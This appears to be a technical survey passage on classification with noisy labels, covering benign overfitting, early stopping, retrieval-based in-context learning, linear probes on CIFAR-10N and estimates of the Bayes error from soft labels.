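The first learner stores the training examples in a table. If an input exactly matches one of them, it returns the stored label, and otherwise it takes a majority vote among the examples with the same informative feature. The middle column gives the average entropy of the prediction on a new input when the training sample is redrawn, which is zero if every sample leads to the same prediction. All five learners memorise the same amount of label noise, but the noise affects their predictions on new inputs by very different amounts.

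One can estimate this variation without held-out labels by training on two disjoint halves of the data and comparing predictions on unlabelled inputs. Nikolaou used this estimate to choose among large models on 15 real data sets with label noise. The extra risk from not choosing the best candidate was 60% lower than with a held-out validation set. The criterion can fail under asymmetric noise because it does not detect noise bias, since a learner that consistently predicts the wrong class varies very little.

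### Why uniform convergence is uninformative here

The standard argument for ERM bounds the noisy excess risk by 2Δ, where Δ is the largest gap between empirical and noisy risk in the class. An interpolator has zero empirical risk, but its noisy risk is at least that of f̃*, which is ρ when the true labels are deterministic and the noise is symmetric. The gap is then at least ρ, and the bound is at least 2ρ. At 40% noise, the bound is at least 0.8, even for a benign interpolator whose actual excess risk tends to zero.

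An interpolator has zero training error, so its noisy risk is at most Δ, and the gap need only be counted once. This bound would be useful if Δ were only slightly larger than ρ, but Δ is much larger for a class that can reproduce any labels. The natural remedy is to consider only the classifiers that the training algorithm returns.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, show that uniform convergence can give a nearly vacuous bound even when it is applied only to the classifiers that training produces. They construct linear classifiers and neural networks, trained by gradient descent, whose test error is below some small ε but for which this bound is larger than 1 − ε. The bound is so large because a classifier trained on one sample can misclassify nearly every example in another, equally typical sample, although its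 true error is small.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adds that nearest-neighbour rules have infinite VC dimension, so earlier work analysed their stability instead. It cautions that uniform convergence might still work for gradient descent with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

### Random networks that fit corrupted labels

An alternative is to analyse one particular interpolator. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) considers a network drawn uniformly at random from all ReLU networks of width W and depth D with bounded weights that fit the training labels. This can't be done in practice, but it shows what the architecture contributes without the optimiser.

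Suppose a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, computes the true labels. Many settings of the large network's weights compute nearly the same function as the small one, because most of the extra weights feed units that never activate. If the labels are correct, these settings make up enough of the volume of interpolating networks that a randomly drawn one probably has an error of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors.

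If m labels are wrong, even if an adversary chose them, the small network no longer fits the data. The proof attaches a set of narrow spikes to it, each of which changes the output near one wrong label and almost nowhere else. The error bound becomes, up to logarithms,

W(wD + m)d/n.

The bound still tends to zero if the network sizes are fixed and the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than n. If a constant share ε of the labels is wrong and the depth grows with n, the bound has a floor of order Wε, which resembles tempered overfitting. With 5% wrong labels and a width of 50, Wε is 2.5, so the bound is uninformative. The result for a constant share holds only over a range of sample sizes, because the logarithmic factor eventually makes the bound diverge. Since this is only an upper bound, it does not show that the networks' excess risk actually has such a floor.

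### Early stopping

Networks often learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual labels, so stopping training early may avoid some of the estimation error. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) reports an experiment with a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with 10% to 60% of the labels flipped. Validation accuracy rose and then fell over 200 epochs, so the final interpolator was worse than the network from earlier in training.

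Choosing when to stop training requires validation data. The validation labels can be noisy too if the noise is symmetric, because clean and noisy risk then rank classifiers in the same order. Toner and Storkey (2024) prove in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* that no other kind of noise guarantees this ranking for every population and every set of classifiers.

Noisy validation labels worked well for deciding when to stop training neural networks. Toner and Storkey tested six loss functions on ten data sets with several kinds of artificial noise. In 93% of the settings, stopping on noisy validation accuracy did at least as well as stopping on clean validation accuracy, or the difference was within the uncertainty. For cross-entropy on MNIST with symmetric noise, the clean test accuracy was 88.4% with noisy early stopping, 88.3% with clean early stopping and 34.2% without early stopping.

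Early stopping can also hurt. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, early stopping with noisy validation labels did worse than full training for all six losses, by up to ten percentage points. It also did worse with clean validation labels, so validation noise was not the main cause. The rule stopped training after ten epochs without improvement, which was probably too soon.

Choosing the depth of a decision tree by noisy validation accuracy gave a worse result. With 42% of the labels moved to a paired class, the selected depth had a clean accuracy 18% below the best. The noise did not change the most likely class for any input, so this gap is noise bias within a restricted set of candidates. When the noise does change the most likely class, early stopping on noisy and clean validation labels gives different results for networks as well.

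Large networks may not need early stopping. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled pictures of cats and dogs and 1,400 pictures of cars with random labels. In smaller or shallower networks, the test error on cats and dogs eventually rose as they memorised the cars. Larger and deeper convolutional networks reached their lowest test error after they had memorised every random label. The result was similar when the randomly labelled pictures were also of cats and dogs. This matters because a network could memorise the cars without changing how it separates cats from dogs.

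They explain how this can happen using a simpler model, a kernel method trained by gradient descent on data where a linear rule sets most labels and a fraction ε are random. The kernel has a linear part, which learns the rule, and a nonlinear part, which lets the method fit the random labels. Let b be the strength of the nonlinear part relative to the linear part. When trained to convergence, the method makes the same predictions on new inputs as ridge regression with penalty b.

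- If b is too small, the final predictor has absorbed too much noise, and stopping earlier is better.
- If b is too large, the predictor improves until it fits every label but remains worse than one with a better kernel.
- At the value between these two regimes, training to the end beats every stopping time and every other kernel in the family.

Their formulas give this best value as (1 − a²)/a², where a = (1 − ε)√(2/π). That is about 1.5 if 20% of the labels are random and about 0.6 if none are. The formulas do not show how a neural network might reach a comparable balance.

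Such comparisons follow one training run over time. A network whose accuracy never declines may still have a large estimation error, because its final risk can be well above that of f̃*.

### What a floor in a learning curve means

To separate the terms experimentally, one can fix the noise, increase the number of examples and measure the error on clean test labels. If the excess risk levels off, the floor is

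[limit of R(f̂) − R(f̃*)] + [R(f̃*) − R(f*)].

The second bracket is the noise bias. The first bracket is zero only if the learner is consistent for the noisy risk, meaning that its noisy risk tends to the minimum (apart from exact ties in the noisy posterior). For the one-nearest-neighbour rule in the running example, the floor is 0.167, nearly twice the noise bias. Linear discriminant analysis also has a floor, even under symmetric noise, where the noise bias is zero.

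If another method has a clearly lower risk on held-out noisy labels at the same sample size, the learner has not reached f̃*. In the running example, the noisy risk tends to 0.33 for a consistent learner and to 0.41 for the one-nearest-neighbour rule. The comparison cannot confirm that a learner has reached f̃*, because even the best method compared may fall short of it.

Training the same learner on correct labels for the same objects shows how much the noise increases excess risk in total, but that increase includes both the noise bias and the extra estimation error. A simulation with known posteriors can separate the two exactly.

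### The retrieval study

The simulation in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, which reverses the label probabilities on part of the feature space, allows such a separation. In-context learning means that a pretrained model classifies a query after reading a few labelled examples, without changing its weights. The study compares examples drawn at random from the correct distribution with the examples nearest to the query in a large corpus, whose labels may follow a different posterior.

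The corpus has 100,000 examples, the feature is uniform on [−1, 1], and the Bayes risk is 0.347. The reversed part covers a share ε of the feature space in 40 evenly spaced strips. The two predictors are a nearest-neighbour vote and TabPFN, a model pretrained for tabular data. The study measures the excess risk at 400 evenly spaced points and averages over five runs.

The noise bias here is ε times the average clean margin, or about 0.306ε. The next table compares it with the excess risk of the vote among the retrieved examples.

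| Share reversed | Noise bias | Excess risk, 16 examples | Excess risk, 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.073 | 0.060 |
| 0.4 | 0.122 | 0.124 | 0.120 |
| 0.5 | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.306 | 0.280 | 0.304 |

With 16 examples, the estimation error is 0.023 when no labels are reversed and −0.026 when all are reversed. The second value is negative because a chance error against the misleading majority gives the right answer. With 512 examples, almost all of the excess risk is noise bias.

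The exception is ε = 0.1, where the excess risk is well below the noise bias. This is probably because each reversed strip is only 0.005 wide, while 512 neighbours cover about 0.01, so about half of the votes come from correctly labelled points outside the strip. Given the same 512 examples, TabPFN had an excess risk of 0.032, close to the noise bias.

With randomly drawn, correctly labelled examples, the vote had an excess risk of 0.128 with 16 examples and 0.018 with 512. Retrieval from the corpus was therefore better until 40% to 50% of the labels were reversed with 16 examples, but only until about 8% were reversed with 512. As the estimation error shrinks, a large corpus has less error to reduce and the noise bias matters more.

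The study also includes a real task, predicting one annotator's ratings of the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale. Annotators disagreed about 40% of the time. With 32 examples, the language model Qwen3.5-4B had an error of 7% when it retrieved from that annotator's own ratings, 48% when it retrieved from all 1,481 annotators and 62% when it retrieved only from the others. A larger model had almost the same errors on the mixed corpora, as one would expect if the bias came from the labels.

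The low errors should be interpreted with caution. With 4, 8, 16 and 32 random examples from the annotator's own ratings, the error was 54%, 48%, 35% and 12%. Each annotator had at most 40 training ratings, and these errors are close to 0.6 × (1 − n/40), where n is the number of examples. This is the pattern one would see if the test sentence were among the annotator's training sentences and the model copied its rating whenever it appeared among the examples.

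### Human labelling errors on CIFAR

Zhu and colleagues test noise-ignorant learning on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A ResNet-50 trained end to end on noisy labels lost accuracy steadily as the noise increased. They therefore propose extracting features with a network pretrained without the noisy labels, and then fitting a linear classifier to the noisy labels as if they were correct.

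With features from DINOv2, a large image model pretrained without labels, the linear classifier reached 99.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, 99.1% with half of the labels flipped at random and 95.5% with 80% flipped. On raw pixels, a linear classifier reached 41.4% with correct labels and 39.4% with half flipped. The accuracy with correct labels mostly reflects approximation error, which depends on the features, while the fall in accuracy as more labels are flipped reflects how much error the noise adds.

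CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N replace the original training labels with labels from human annotators. Three annotators labelled each CIFAR-10N image. The "aggregate" set uses the majority label, "random 1" uses one annotator's label, and "worst" uses a wrong label if any of the three gave one. The shares of wrong labels in the table come from *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026). ProMix was the strongest rival on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

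| Training labels | Wrong | Linear, DINOv2 features | Linear, ResNet-50 features | ProMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N aggregate | 9.0% | 98.69% | 91.78% | 97.65% |
| CIFAR-10N random 1 | 17.2% | 98.80% | 91.66% | 97.39% |
| CIFAR-10N worst | 40.2% | 95.71% | 87.84% | 96.34% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 83.17% | 57.95% | 73.79% |

The simple method led everywhere except on the worst labels, where ProMix was 0.6 points better. Its lead depends on the features, since the same linear classifier did worse than ProMix on every set when it used a ResNet-50 pretrained on CIFAR images without labels. The DINOv2 results show that good features can make special treatment of noise unnecessary, but not that ignoring noise is the best way to train a given network.

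Even with DINOv2 features, ignoring the noise was not always best. Replacing cross-entropy with the sigmoid loss, a symmetric loss, raised accuracy on the worst labels to 96.66%, above ProMix, but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100N from 83.17% to 82.03%.

Fine-tuning the feature extractor shows the trade-off between class error and memorisation. With a smaller DINOv2 model, fine-tuning after the linear fit raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2% on correct CIFAR-10 labels but lowered it from 91.1% to 67.4% on the worst labels.

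The loss of accuracy depends on the kind of noise as well as its rate. The linear classifier on DINOv2 features lost 0.15 points with 40% symmetric noise and 3.5 points with the worst human labels, which have the same share of errors. With artificial noise that depended on the image, its accuracy was 98.2% at a noise rate of 30%, 93.4% at 40% and 74.7% at 50%.

### How much of CIFAR-10N lacks signal

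The earlier estimate that the clean and noisy Bayes classifiers disagree on at most 4% of the images is for the worst set, where 40.21% of the labels are wrong. It is the share of test images with an estimated relative signal strength of zero, meaning that two linear classifiers on DINOv2 features, one trained on clean labels and one on noisy labels, predict different classes for them.

The two classifiers have accuracies of 99.25% and 95.71%, so they must disagree on at least 3.5% of the test images. The estimate of 4% therefore adds little information beyond the loss of accuracy, and it cannot show whether this loss comes from noise bias or from the noisy classifier failing to reach f̃*.

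Sampling error in the noisy classifier would make the estimate too high, but the linear form could bias it in either direction. If annotators confuse two classes only in an unusual kind of picture, a linear function may miss the change in the most likely label. It may also spread the effect of the confusion to pictures that were labelled well. Estimating the noisy posterior with a more flexible method and more annotations per image would help separate these cases.

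Researchers still use these benchmarks in 2026. Hu and Ma include both among seven test collections for robust losses, and *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization* (2026) uses the method of Zhu and colleagues as a strong baseline. On the milder CIFAR-10N sets, accuracy is now close to what correct labels give. On random 1 it is 98.80%, compared with 99.25% for correct labels and the same features. The gap is larger on CIFAR-100N, where the corresponding figures are 83.17% and 92.85%.

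### Estimating the Bayes error

The difference between those accuracies is not an excess risk, because a classifier trained on correct labels may also be far from f*. Measuring excess risk requires the Bayes risk, also called the Bayes error, which is usually unknown for real data.

The nearest-neighbour rule gives a classical estimate of the Bayes error. For two classes and correct labels, the Bayes error lies between (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2 and r, where r is the rule's limiting error. In the test-score example r is 1/3, so the Bayes error lies between 0.21 and 0.33, and its true value is 0.25. If the labels are noisy, the same calculation bounds the noisy Bayes risk instead. With deterministic true labels and symmetric noise at rate ρ, the lower bound equals ρ, although the clean Bayes error is zero.

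These limits hold for infinite samples. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) tests such estimators on tasks with exactly known class probabilities, using samples of 200 to 2,000 cases. Knowing the probabilities also makes it possible to measure accuracy better, by scoring each prediction by the probability that it is right instead of by one randomly drawn label. The measured accuracy then cannot exceed the Bayes accuracy by luck.

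Another approach estimates the Bayes error from soft labels, which are estimates of η(x) for individual objects. For two classes, it averages min(η(x), 1 − η(x)) over a sample, without using the features. If each soft label is the share of annotators who chose class 1, the estimate is too low on average, and with one annotator it is always zero. In the test-score example, the average estimate is 0.167 with three annotators and 0.245 with 50.

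Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, prove that this bias shrinks like 1/m if the posterior stays away from 1/2, and like 1/√m in the worst case. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 annotations per image, their bound on the bias is 0.003, while the best earlier bound was 0.56.

An estimate of the Bayes error can have a small bias in this sense and still be the wrong reference point. The soft labels in CIFAR-10H come from people who saw the shrunken images, whereas the original CIFAR-10 labels can be thought of as assigned before shrinking. The Bayes error estimated from the soft labels is higher than the test error of an existing image classifier, which would be impossible if both referred to the same labels. Annotators' mistakes cause the same problem. If each annotator independently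 errs with probability 0.2 on objects whose true label is certain, the estimate tends to 0.2 instead of zero as m grows.

Ushio and colleagues correct distorted soft labels using one hard label per object, drawn from the right distribution. The corrected values can be calibrated, so that 70% of objects with value 0.7 belong to class 1, and still give the wrong Bayes error. In the test-score example, assigning 0.5 to everyone is perfectly calibrated but gives an estimated Bayes error of 0.5.

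Their method, isotonic calibration, sorts the objects by soft label and fits the non-decreasing sequence closest to the hard labels in squared error. The estimate converges to the Bayes error if the soft labels rank the objects correctly, even if their values are wrong. Class-conditional noise preserves this ranking, so a good estimate of the noisy posterior could serve as the soft label. But the hard labels must be clean. With the recorded labels in the running example, the method would return the noisy Bayes risk of 0.33.

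Other work extends these estimates beyond the plain error rate. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) covers problems where false alarms and missed cases are weighted differently. It replaces the average above with the average of min((1 − α)η(x), α(1 − η(x))), where α is the weight on false alarms and 1 − α is the weight on missed cases. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) estimates the best achievable balanced error and AUC, on the grounds that the error rate summarises performance poorly when classes are unbalanced or labels are noisy.
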